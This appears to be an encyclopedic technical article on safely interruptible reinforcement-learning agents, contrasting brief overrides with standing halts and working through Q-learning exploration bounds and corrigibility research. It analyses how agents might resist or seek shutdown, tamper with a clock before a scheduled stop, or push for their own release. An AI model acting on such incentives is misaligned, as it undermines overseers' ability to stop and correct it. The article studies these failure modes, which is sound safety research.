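# Temporary interruptions and standing halts in the theory of safely interruptible agents

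## Interruptible agents and the question of what ends an interruption

An agent, here a machine that learns by trial and error, is safely interruptible if people can stop or steer it while it is learning without teaching it to avoid being stopped or to get itself stopped on purpose. Formal work on the subject began in 2016, when Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a definition and a set of proofs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* treats an interruption as temporary. An outside order replaces the agent's behaviour for a while, and then the agent chooses for itself again.

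A factory that shuts down a robot arm after an accident will normally keep it off until somebody responsible has inspected it and agreed to restart it, and nobody can say beforehand how long that will take. Many real stops are like this, and whether the theory holds for them depends on some details of how these agents learn.

### Learning from reward

Orseau and Armstrong work within reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from the results of its actions. At each time step, the agent is in a situation called a state. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and moves to a new state. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy.

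The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 with γ at 0.99, which is worth 0.86 today if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. One can read the discount as impatience or as a constant chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step. On the second reading, an agent with γ at 0.99 plans as if it had about a hundred steps left. Some tasks do end, and this is usually modeled with an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward.

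The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the state's value is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. In practice, the agent does not know how its environment works and has to estimate values from experience. Many methods keep a table in which each entry Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s, and they correct one entry after every step.

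Two of these methods matter here, because they correct the table in different ways. Q-learning uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is a learning rate that sets how far the estimate moves. The max picks out the best action available in the new state, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, has the same rule except that the value of the action the agent actually takes next stands in place of the max.

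For example, suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the new state, one action is worth 10 and another is worth 2, and the agent, exploring at random, takes the worse one. Q-learning uses the value of the best action, so it raises the estimate to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 7. Sarsa uses the value of the action taken, so it lowers the estimate to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 3.4.

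Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether the agent learns about the same policy that it follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the consequences with a walk along a cliff. The shortest route runs right by the edge, and an agent that sometimes steps at random will sometimes fall off. Q-learning still learns the edge route, because that route is best for an agent that makes no random steps. Sarsa takes the falls into account and learns a path further from the edge.

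Both lessons are valid. Sarsa's answer is sensible for an agent that will keep taking random steps, and if those steps are phased out in the right way during training, Sarsa ends up with the same values as Q-learning.

### The robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong introduce their problem with the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay indoors and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so the designers give it a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and when it rains while the robot is outside, a human has to hurry out, shut it down and carry it in, and the robot gets no reward for that trip.

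The robot treats the rain, the human and the lost reward alike as facts about going outside. It cannot tell a property of the job from a precaution its owners take, so the interventions bias it towards staying in and sorting. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward function, so the robot drifts away from the intended behaviour only because people intervene to protect it.

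Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if operators mostly step in when a trip is going badly, the remaining trips make the route look safer than it is.

Orseau and Armstrong's fix is to move the interruption out of the environment and into the agent. The operator temporarily forces the robot's own behaviour, as if the robot had decided by itself to head indoors, instead of changing what happens to it when it goes outside. The environment then works as it did before, and the interruption is just an odd choice of action, which an off-policy learner can handle. In the small case above, the arithmetic is the same whether the operator or the agent's own random exploration forced the poorer action. Q-learning still values the step by what the best next action would have brought,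 while Sarsa gives it a lower value. Here that reduction does not fade with time, because Orseau and Armstrong want an interruption, once called for, to become ever more certain to take effect.

Once the human in the story has carried the robot inside, it is free to sort boxes or go out again. The story leaves out any step in which someone has to switch the robot back on or decide whether it should go back to work.

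### Acting as if no interruption will come again

An agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions it meets while learning have no lasting effect on how it behaves when left alone. Orseau and Armstrong say it should act "as if it would never be interrupted again". No matter how many wet afternoons have interrupted its work, the warehouse robot should go out for boxes as readily as a robot that works where it never rains.

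The phrase describes the agent's behavior, so a safely interruptible agent need not falsely believe that its operators have gone away. Because the property concerns the long run, the agent may also pick up a bias from early interruptions, as long as the bias wears off. The property rules out learning to seek interruptions as well as learning to avoid them, since both would be equally troublesome.

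Q-learning has the property without modification. Sarsa needs a small change to its correction rule to have it. On an interrupted step, the changed rule uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) described some uses when it announced the work. Engineers who train a Mars rover on Earth may shut it down whenever it strays out of bounds, put it back at the start and turn it on again. Nobody will be on Mars to do this, so the rover should not have learned behaviour that depends on these interruptions. Similarly, a delivery vehicle that its owners do not yet fully trust should not learn to drive differently when supervised. Safe interruptibility seems well suited to these modest, practical aims.

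Its effect on very capable agents is more disputed. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result about an idealised agent that learns to behave well in a very broad class of environments but is too demanding for any computer to run. They present this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. In *Interruptibility* (2017), an entry in an online reference work, Yudkowsky objected that the paper does not cover an agent that wants a particular outcome and realises it must stay switched on to get it. He argued that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, and that such an agent could anticipate the first one.

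The idealised agent plans as though its choices will always take effect, so it never accounts for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent that does account for them, and picks the plan that yields the most reward given that they will come, is not in general safely interruptible. Their theorem about the idealised agent therefore shows that great learning ability and safe interruptibility can go together, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

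### Off buttons and corrigibility

The idea is older than the 2016 paper. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traces it to a puzzle about off buttons that he described in 2010. A clever machine with an off button has a motive to get control of the button before it does anything suspicious. Some people had suggested making the machine believe that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong argued that "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that planting a falsehood in a very intelligent system could have unforeseeable effects.

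Armstrong proposed changing what the machine values without changing its beliefs. Suppose the shutdown signal travels along a wire, and a chance event on the wire either lets it through or blocks it. The designers alter the machine's goals so that it values both outcomes equally. It will then behave as if the signal could never get through, while knowing that it can. The later phrase about never being interrupted again recognisably derives from this idea. For a learning agent, the adjustment becomes a reward that compensates for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong describe it as a first attempt at their problem, suited to a single interruption, whereas they wanted a method that would work for many.

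*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), published the same year, treats the off button as part of a wider problem. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though most goals give an agent some reason to resist one. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts one last time. A good design should shut down when the button is pressed, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too, and should otherwise do its job. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all of these demands.

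When the 2016 paper appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, wrote that both lines of work formalise a part of corrigibility. The earlier work is about making agents indifferent to programmers changing their goals, while safe interruptibility is about making them indifferent to programmers changing what they do from day to day.

They also differ in what comes after the stop, though neither paper discusses this much. In the model of Soares and colleagues, shutdown is the last event, so the model cannot represent a wish to be switched on again. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the agent soon resumes work, so it would have little reason for such a wish. Arbital's wiki article *Utility indifference* discusses both an advanced agent that lets people shut it down or suspend it to disk and a learning agent that people can force to do nothing "for a period of time".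 An agent suspended to disk can resume, but it stays stopped until someone restarts it.

### Overrides and standing halts

An interruption is any period in which a human's or designer's order overrides or blocks the agent's own choice of action. An override is an interruption that replaces the agent's action at a given step without changing how its environment works. A standing halt is a stop that stays in force until the principal lifts it. The principal is the person or body whose instructions the agent is meant to follow and who is entitled to lift the halt. Lifting the halt is called release. The agent's return to work is called resumption, which may need a separate order.

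A driving instructor who uses a second brake pedal is performing an override. When the pupil approaches a junction too fast, the instructor presses the pedal, the car slows, and a moment later the pupil is driving again. Nobody gives the pupil permission to resume, and the pupil can't usefully do anything to regain control sooner.

A stop-work order on a building site is a standing halt. When an inspector finds a fault, the builders stop work until the inspector withdraws the order, which may take a day or half a year. The contractor loses money the whole time, so he has a good reason to fix the fault. He has an equally good reason to call the inspector every morning, make the fault look fixed, or look for a more lenient official who could lift the order.

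Orseau and Armstrong were aware that longer stops might raise new problems. In their closing remarks they consider an agent that its operators interrupt every night at two o'clock for one hour, or one that is told in advance when a stop will begin and how long it will last. Such an agent should prepare so that the stop does little harm to its current tasks, and they write that this "may require a completely different solution". These interruptions still end at a set time, whereas a standing halt lasts until a person decides to end it, and an agent may be able to influence that decision.

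This leaves two questions. One is which existing results still hold after the change. The proofs concern agents that repeatedly regain control of their actions and so can keep exploring, which a halt of unknown length may prevent.

The other question is whether a halted agent gains a reason to bring about its own resumption. Safe interruptibility requires that an agent not learn to prevent or seek interruptions, but it does not cover cutting short one that has already begun. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again also treats everything after its release as uninterrupted work, which may lead it to overvalue release.

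## How an interruption starts, lasts and ends in the original model

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme as a triple ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩, where I is an initiation function, θ is a bound on the interruption probability and π^INT is an interruption policy. The scheme contains no rule for ending an interruption, but following it through a single time step shows how one ends.

### One step of time

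At the start of step t, the agent has a history of all its past actions and observations, including rewards. The initiation function takes this history and returns a number between 0 and 1. The number might be 1 when a robot's sensors show that it is at the edge of a cliff, or when an operator has sent a specific signal by remote control, and 0 at all other times. The designers fix these conditions in advance so that not just anyone can interrupt the robot.

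A random draw then determines whether the interruption takes effect. With probability θ·I it does, and the agent's action comes from π^INT, which may make the robot step back from the cliff or stop moving. Otherwise the action comes from the agent's own base policy, π. The environment responds with a new observation, the history grows by one entry, and step t + 1 begins with a new value of I and a new draw.

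Orseau and Armstrong write all this as an operator that turns a base policy into an interruptible one:

INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a after history h. The right side averages the two policies' probabilities for that action, weighting each policy by the chance that the agent follows it. Suppose that at the cliff the robot's own rule is to go forward with probability 0.8 and back with probability 0.2, while π^INT always goes back. If I is 1 and θ is 0.9, the robot goes back with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and forward with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Away from the cliff, I is 0, so the π^INT term vanishes and the robot follows its own rule.

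The formula does not change the environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments, contrasts this kind of override with forcing the agent to stay in the same state. If an operator locks a robot's wheels, the robot can choose "forward" without moving, and its experience will then show that going forward at this spot achieves nothing. Under an override, the robot's experience contains the action "stay", followed by what staying normally leads to.

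### The button and the person who presses it

Orseau and Armstrong explain in a remark after the definition that I and θ give the probability that an interruption takes effect once somebody has pressed the stop button or sent a digitally signed message. θ is therefore not the chance that somebody presses the button, and both I and θ are parts of the agent. The press itself happens in the environment, and the agent observes it as it would observe rain.

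Suppose an operator holds the button down during 5% of all steps, and θ is 0.9. Interruptions then take effect on 4.5% of steps. The designers chose the value of θ, but how often the operator holds the button down may change with the robot's behavior, since an operator will watch a robot more closely if it drops things.

The remark covers only pressing the button. Releasing it is also an action within the environment that the agent can observe, but Orseau and Armstrong do not discuss it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), which extends the theory to several agents that learn side by side, comes closer to doing so. In its model, the agent observes the state of a stop button before it chooses each action. The variable I is 1 if the button is pushed and 0 if it is released, so the interruption follows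 the button's position from one step to the next.

The length of a stop depends on how the button works. If the button springs back when released, the agent is free at the next step. If it stays down, the agent remains under the interruption policy π^INT until somebody pulls the button out again, except on steps where the random draw fails to trigger the interruption. The scheme does not distinguish between a brief interruption and a standing halt.

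### An option without a termination condition

Orseau and Armstrong note that their framework resembles the older options framework, which gives a learning agent behaviours that last more than one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by an initiation set, a policy and a termination condition. The initiation set contains the states in which the agent may begin the option. The termination condition, β, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

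For example, the agent can begin an option for opening a door only where there is a door. Under the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option terminates when the door is open. After each step, the option stops with the probability that β assigns to the new state. Otherwise, the agent continues to follow the option's policy. When the option stops, the agent may choose another.

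In an interruption scheme, I plays the role of the initiation set and π^INT that of the option's policy, but nothing corresponds to β. Sutton and colleagues also show that an ordinary single action is an option whose β is 1 in every state, so it always ends after one step. An interruption in the 2016 scheme has the same form. An interruption that looks long to an onlooker is a series of one-step interruptions, each with its own value of I and its own draw.

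In the 2016 paper's formula, the conditions for starting and continuing an interruption are the same. The name "initiation function" and the description of θ·I as the probability of starting an interruption suggest instead something that begins and then runs for a while.

This matters whenever a sensible rule for stopping differs from the rule for starting. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose steering a safety system or a remote pilot can briefly take over. In one of their tests, a supervisor may take control once the nearest other aircraft is less than 2 metres away, and it gives control back when all of them are more than 3 metres away. If the nearest aircraft is 2.5 metres away, the supervisor should keep control if it already has it and stay out if it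 does not, so a function of the current distance alone cannot represent the rule. With a single threshold at 2 metres, control could switch back and forth every few steps as aircraft drifted across it.

Conrad and colleagues add a termination function, ζ, to the 2016 triple, which had none. It gives the probability that a supervisor hands control back, and it depends on the history and on how many steps the override has lasted. They also add a variable that records who is in control, so that I applies only while the drone's own policy is in control. They set θ to 1 because they assume that an override in real use always takes effect. A stop of fixed length is then one where ζ becomes 1 after a set number of steps.

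Their results give a reason to consider an interruption's duration separately. They flew each simulated mission twice under the same conditions, once with interruptions and once without, and counted the pairs in which only the interrupted flight failed. With a standard policy that keeps a memory from step to step, this happened in about 30% of pairs after four interruptions of five steps each, 37% after two of ten steps, and 48% after one of twenty. The figure was about 35% after three interruptions of ten steps, although these lasted longer in total than the single interruption of twenty.

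Harm was therefore more closely related to the length of the longest unbroken override than to the total time under override. The result comes from a simplified two-dimensional simulation. It also concerns how a trained drone flies after it regains control, whereas safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns. Still, the 2016 scheme has no variable that could record the difference between one stop of twenty steps and four stops of five steps each.

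The notation of Conrad and colleagues could describe a standing halt if ζ stayed at 0 until a release order arrived, but they do not study that case. Their steps last a tenth of a second, and their scripted supervisors may impose an override for at most 60 steps, or six seconds.

### What can bring an interruption to an end

In the 2016 scheme, then, an interruption goes on for as long as I stays at 1 and the draws keep succeeding.

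Sometimes the environment changes without the agent doing anything. The rain stops or a child wanders out of the robot's path, and I falls to 0.

The interruption policy, π^INT, can also end an interruption by removing its cause. A robot that backs away from a cliff is soon no longer on the verge of it. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of Adam, who takes over his self-driving car to brake whenever it is going fast and the car behind is not too close. Braking slows the car, which removes the reason for the interruption. This kind of ending depends on both the designers' choice of π^INT and how the environment works.

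Whether an interruption continues depends partly on whether the response leaves the trigger in place. Orseau and Armstrong mention the verge of a cliff as a possible trigger and stopping all motion as a possible interruption policy. If a designer combines the two, the robot freezes at the edge. It is still there on the next step, so I is still 1, and the interruption repeats for as long as the draws succeed. The halt therefore has no fixed length.

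A human can also withdraw the signal. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) uses a small grid world in which a simulated person walks a fixed route and occasionally touches a stop button. While the person is at the button, remote control moves the agent away from its work. When the person leaves after a certain period, the agent resumes its task. The 2016 scheme treats people as part of the environment, so the environment also ends this kind of interruption. But an agent may be able to influence people, unlike the weather.

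Riedl and Harrison are unusual in giving a separate procedure for returning the agent to work. They need one because their method switches the interrupted agent's sensors and motor commands to a simulated copy of the world. When the human decides to release the agent, a duplicate controls the physical body using a frozen policy, while the agent itself keeps learning in the simulation. The simulation ends and learning in the real world resumes only when the body reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received.

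The remaining way for an interruption to end is a failed draw, which originates in the agent because θ is part of it. If I stays at 1 and θ is 0.9, an unbroken run of interrupted steps lasts ten steps on average, and at θ = 0.99 it lasts a hundred. With θ = 0.999 and one-second steps, a one-hour stop would leave the agent free for 3.6 seconds on average, and the chance of no gap would be less than 3%.

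A gap of this kind usually doesn't end the interruption for good, since I is still 1 at the next step and another draw follows. But on its free step the agent follows its own policy, and it may move to a state where I is 0. The frozen robot at the cliff could escape this way, and the direction it would go depends on what it has learned.

The original model does not treat a decision to let the agent resume work as a separate way for an interruption to end. Such a decision can enter the model only as a change in what the agent observes, and it then has the same effect on I as the end of a rain shower. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for overseeing large groups of AI agents, cites the 2016 paper for the ability to stop an agent and recommends adding safe resumption procedures, so that work can restart if an analysis finds that the interruption was unwarranted. This presupposes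 that the agent waits while somebody carries out the analysis.

### Halts that need a memory

Interruptions are most strictly limited to single steps in the part of the theory that deals with Q-learning and Sarsa. There, Orseau and Armstrong assume a Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They also let I and π^INT depend only on the current state. An order that an operator gave ten minutes ago therefore cannot affect I unless the state still contains some trace of it.

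Orseau and Armstrong explain in a footnote that most of their results do not need the restriction, which they adopted to simplify the proofs. The environment would remain Markovian even if I depended on the past, because I acts only on the agent's policy. Their general definition, which covers all computable environments, already lets I depend on the whole history.

The original model can express a standing halt, although none of its examples is one. Let I be 1 whenever the history contains a stop order with no later release order, and 0 otherwise. If π^INT does nothing, the agent stays still until the release order arrives, whether that takes a minute or a year. A designer who prefers the Markov version can get the same effect by making "halted" part of the state.

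The fit is still imperfect in two ways. As long as θ is below 1, the halt has gaps, as with the one-hour stop, in which the agent can act although nobody has released it. The history also lists actions and observations without recording which policy supplied each action, so the initiation function, I, can depend on the time since a stop order but not directly on the time since the interruption took effect. The drone model solves this second problem by recording who is in control.

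*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) presents a more general model, which replaces the triple with a single function. The function takes the agent's policy and the current state and returns the probability that the agent will actually carry out each action. Because the policy is an input, the function can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only when satisfied. How long the agent is held up then depends on what the supervisor finds. This model does not add memory, however. The supervisor inspects the network anew at each step, and earlier findings have no effect unless the state records them.

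### Stops on a timetable

Orseau and Armstrong leave the nightly stop at two o'clock to future work. The difficulty is in what the designers want from the agent, since the notation can already describe such a stop. If the agent's observations include a clock, the function I can be 1 from two until three and 0 for the rest of the day.

A safely interruptible robot acts as if no further interruption will come. Even one minute before a scheduled two o'clock stop, it will start a two-hour job or lift a heavy crate off a shelf if that would be best without the interruption. To put the crate down in time, as its designers would want, the robot must let the coming stop affect its choices. But a robot that takes the stop into account and only seeks the most reward may find that tampering with the clock earns more reward than putting down the crate. Orseau and Armstrong had good reason to doubt that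 their method would cover such stops.

In their drone study, Conrad and colleagues fix the starting step and length of each interruption in advance, but the drone gets no notice. Their improved designs receive a flag showing that a supervisor replaced the previous action, which helps the drone recover after a takeover but not prepare for one.

### Where the assumption is stated

Orseau and Armstrong explicitly study temporary interruptions. They write in their introduction that they "forcibly temporarily change the behaviour of the agent itself", and in their conclusion they suggest that operators might use a robot for a while for a task it never learned. Langlois and Everitt also read the interruptions as temporary, and describe them as replacing the agent's policy with another.

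The formal definitions do not contain this restriction. Safe interruptibility has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, including a function that is 1 after every possible history combined with a policy of never moving. Under that scheme, no change in the weather and no human signal would ever end the interruption. The agent would act freely only when a random draw failed to interrupt it, which Orseau and Armstrong allow so that the agent can keep exploring. The definitions therefore guarantee the agent occasional free steps, but not that any halt will end.

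The original model implicitly lets an agent return to work without anybody's permission. This is harmless for a robot that has just backed away from a cliff. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, however, introduces safe interruptibility with agents that somebody has to turn off for maintenance, an upgrade or because of imminent danger. A robot in for repair should stay off until the technician has finished, and the 2016 scheme can represent this only if its designers write the technician's consent into I.

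## Why the learning proofs need the agent to get free again

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out what an action is worth by taking it. If an operator holds a robot still, the robot can learn little about any action except standing still. Orseau and Armstrong therefore leave random gaps in an interruption, during which the agent chooses its own actions. Their proof for Q-learning relies on these free steps, so it applies only to halts that leave enough of them.

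### What the definition compares

To judge an agent that spends part of its time under somebody else's control, Orseau and Armstrong take the history that the interrupted agent has actually produced up to step t. They then ask how much reward two policies would earn if each took over from that point with no further interruptions. One is the agent's own base policy, π. The other is π^µ, the best possible policy for the environment, µ. Write V_t(π) and V_t(π^µ) for the two amounts. The base policy is an asymptotically optimal extension of the interrupted policy if, with probability 1,

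V_t(π^µ) − V_t(π) → 0 as t → ∞

A base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π^INT, there is a sequence of values θ_t that rises to 1 and for which the gap between the base policy's value and the optimal value goes to zero. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero, so the agent can keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

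Both policies start from the same history because some environments allow irreversible mistakes. If a robot has already driven off a cliff, its performance is compared with the best a robot could do from the bottom.

The comparison also applies at every step of a halt, to what the agent would do if somebody released it then. A robot halted in a corner since March must still get closer and closer to the best behaviour on release, unless it had already reached that behaviour in March. But it gains no experience in the corner that could bring it closer.

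The proof that a learning agent meets the definition rules out setting θ to 1 from the start. The definition itself allows this, since a sequence that is always 1 has 1 as its limit. Orseau and Armstrong even write that θ should reach 1 in the limit "or before, if possible".

### What Q-learning needs

The theorem for Q-learning requires an environment that has a finite number of states and is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. Rewards must stay within fixed bounds. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The base policy must end up choosing the action with the highest estimate. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often under the policy it actually follows, interruptions included.

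A common choice of learning rate is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the state-action pair. This meets the condition because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the squares add up to about 1.64. The learning rate is 0 on steps when the agent does not try the pair. As Langlois and Everitt point out, this means the sum can be infinite only if the agent keeps coming back to the pair.

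A few tries are not enough, because each entry in the table depends on other entries that may still be wrong. The warehouse robot earns nothing for going outside, only for carrying a box there. If the table starts at 0 everywhere, the robot enters 0 for going outside after its first trip, because the entries for what it can do outdoors are still 0. It can correct that entry only by making another trip after it has learned what carrying is worth, so if a halt begins before that trip, the entry stays at 0.

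Q-learning needs the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, note that it puts no other strong requirement on how the agent behaves while it learns, so the agent could even act at random. *AI Safety Gridworlds* accordingly attributes Q-learning's safe interruptibility to the fact that it does not depend on which policy produces its experience, as long as the agent keeps exploring. An agent that stops exploring and always takes the action with the highest current estimate will in general fail to find the best policy, even if nobody ever interrupts it.

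Interruptions make it harder for an agent to visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores a very wide range of changes to an agent's actions if the agent meets this condition. They warn that occasional random actions by the agent do not guarantee that it will, because a supervisor may replace those actions too. In one of their experiments, an agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. To ensure enough exploration, they sent it 10% of the time to the task it had not chosen.

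### A lower bound on trying an action

Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules for θ under which the agent explores enough, and they prove this with a lower bound.

Their agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one of its m actions at random. Suppose it is visiting state s for the nth time. It will try a particular action a if the interruption fails to take effect, the agent explores, and its random choice falls on a. This gives

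P(a | s) ≥ (1 − θ·I(s)) · ε · 1/m ≥ (1 − θ) · ε · 1/m

The second step replaces I(s) with 1, its largest possible value. The bound therefore covers the worst case, in which somebody presses the button at every visit.

The first schedule sets ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to the state and c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. The bound becomes cc′/(m·n(s)). Its sum over all visits is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, if the chances of independent events add up to infinity, infinitely many of those events happen. The agent's choices are not independent, since what it tries on one visit changes its estimates on the next, so Singh and colleagues use an extended form of the lemma that allows for this. Because the environment is communicating, an agent that keeps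 trying every action wherever it goes will keep reaching every state.

The square roots are there because the agent explores only when it isn't interrupted, so the probability of exploring is multiplied by the probability of not being interrupted. That product can fall no faster than c/n(s), the limit Singh and colleagues set for exploration alone. At the ten-thousandth visit to a state, with c close to 1, an agent that is never interrupted can act at random as rarely as once in 10,000 visits, while the interruptible agent has to do so in about one of every 100 visits on which it isn't interrupted.

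Even so, learning under constant interruption is extremely slow. Suppose an agent has four actions, c = c′ = 1, and somebody holds the button down throughout. An action that neither the agent's own estimates nor the interruption policy favours has about 3.6 expected tries in the first million visits and fewer than two more in the next 999 million. The theorem still holds because the expected total grows without limit.

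The second schedule depends on the clock, with ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t at step t. The proof uses the environment's diameter M. The agent can get from any state to any other within M steps on average if it takes a suitable route. Orseau and Armstrong consider the chance that the agent is free and exploring for 2M steps in a row and follows that route, which shrinks like a power of 1/log t. Any power of log t grows more slowly than t, so these chances also add up to infinity, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

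The argument requires more when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues count exploration only when all the agents explore at once and none is interrupted. With θ at 0.99 and both buttons pressed, two agents are free at the same time on only one step in 10,000.

### How long a halt holds

The 2016 paper does not spell out the consequence for a long halt, but it follows from the bound. The theorem allows someone to hold the button down forever because the agent still gets free infinitely often. The agent needs these free steps to keep learning, but it is not halted during them.

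Each step has its own random draw, so the probability that a halt holds throughout is the product of the values of θ at each step. If θ stays at 0.99, a 100-step halt holds with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Under the first schedule with c′ = 1, θ reaches 0.99 at the ten-thousandth visit to a state. Under the second, also with c′ = 1, θ is only about 0.928 after a million steps, and a 60-step halt then holds with probability about 0.011.

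The table applies the same calculation to a robot that takes one step per second, with c′ = 1. Under the first schedule, each second the robot stands in a state counts as another visit to it, so θ rises slowly during the halt.

| Schedule for θ | When the halt begins | θ at that point | Chance that a one-minute halt holds | Chance that a one-hour halt holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/√n(s) | 10,000th visit | 0.990 | 0.55 | practically 0 |
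| 1 − 1/√n(s) | 1,000,000th visit | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 1 − 1/log t | step 1 million | 0.928 | 0.011 | practically 0 |
| 1 − 1/log t | step 1 billion | 0.952 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

Under the first schedule, the robot would need about 128 billion earlier visits to its current state for a one-hour halt to hold with probability 0.99. At one visit per second, that would take roughly four thousand years.

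Under the second schedule, an operator who holds the button down from step one million to step two million still leaves the robot free on about 70,000 of those steps. The robot explores on only about 7% of the free steps. On the rest, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best, which usually means continuing the work the operator wanted to stop.

A designer can make the halt much more reliable by choosing a smaller c′, since the proof works for any value above 0. With c′ = 0.001, the one-minute halt at step one million holds with probability 0.996. But c′ also multiplies the chance of trying each action. For the four-action agent, the expected number of tries in a million visits would fall from 3.6 to 0.0036, so in most runs of that length it would never try the action. The designer therefore has to trade a more reliable halt against faster learning.

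### Closing the gaps

An engineer would probably not accept an emergency stop that releases the agent at random. One fix is to set θ to 1 when a halt begins and keep it there until release. Another is to make a single draw when somebody presses the button, instead of a new one at every step. With θ at 0.99, a 100-step halt then lasts until release with probability 0.99 instead of 0.37. On average, one press in a hundred has no effect, but the agent stays stopped for the whole halt whenever a press works.

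With either repair, the proof depends on the agent being released. If the agent is never released and the interruption policy is to stand still, it tries only one action in one state from then on. This violates the conditions that the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often and that each pair's learning rates add up to infinity. The environment is still communicating, because there is a path from the robot's corner to every other part of the warehouse, even though the robot never takes it. If the designers record "halted" as part of the state, reachability fails too, because no path leads from the halted states back to the others.

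This failure is harmless if nobody ever releases the robot, but nobody knows in advance which halts will be permanent. A robot that comes back to work after standing still for half a year acts on the table it had when the halt began, including any entries it never had the chance to correct. The theorem guarantees good behaviour only in the limit of endless experience, so it guarantees nothing about the day of release.

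El Mhamdi and colleagues split safe interruptibility into two conditions. Interruptions must leave the agent able to explore everything, and the way it corrects its estimates from a given experience must not depend on θ. A halt without release breaks only the first condition. The agent stops learning about most of its environment, but Q-learning still does not teach it to resist being stopped. Its estimates may be too high or too low where it has had little experience. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that interruptions can cause an agent to update some state-action pairs much more often than others.

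Regular releases can restore the exploration condition, but not if the agent is always interrupted in the same situation. Suppose a safety system stops a robot whenever it reaches the edge of a loading dock, backs it away and releases it a minute later. Every halt ends, but the robot never chooses its own action at the edge. Orseau and Armstrong warn that always interrupting an agent in specific situations, as in this example, can prevent it from learning the best policy.

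The timing of releases matters as well. Suppose each halt lasts twice as long as the one before, while the free spells between halts all have the same length. The total time t then roughly doubles with each spell, so if exploration falls as c/log t, the exploration rate in the jth spell is proportional to 1/j. The chance of exploring for 2M steps in a row and then trying a particular action is proportional to 1/j to the power 2M + 1. These chances add up to a finite number, so the argument for the second schedule no longer guarantees enough exploration, even though every halt ends.

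Three sufficient conditions follow from the argument of Singh and colleagues. First, every halt must end. Second, whenever no halt is in force, the agent must have at least some fixed chance of choosing its own action in every state. Third, its exploration rate should fall with the number of free visits to a state, so that the rate does not fall during a halt. Under these conditions, θ can be 1 throughout every halt, and the agent still tries every state-action pair infinitely often, so Q-learning still finds the best policy.

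Experiments usually have releases built in. Riedl and Harrison trained their grid-world agent for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. The simulated person who could press the stop button moved every five steps, so they soon wandered off. The test never included a halt that outlasted the trial.

### An agent that needs long free stretches

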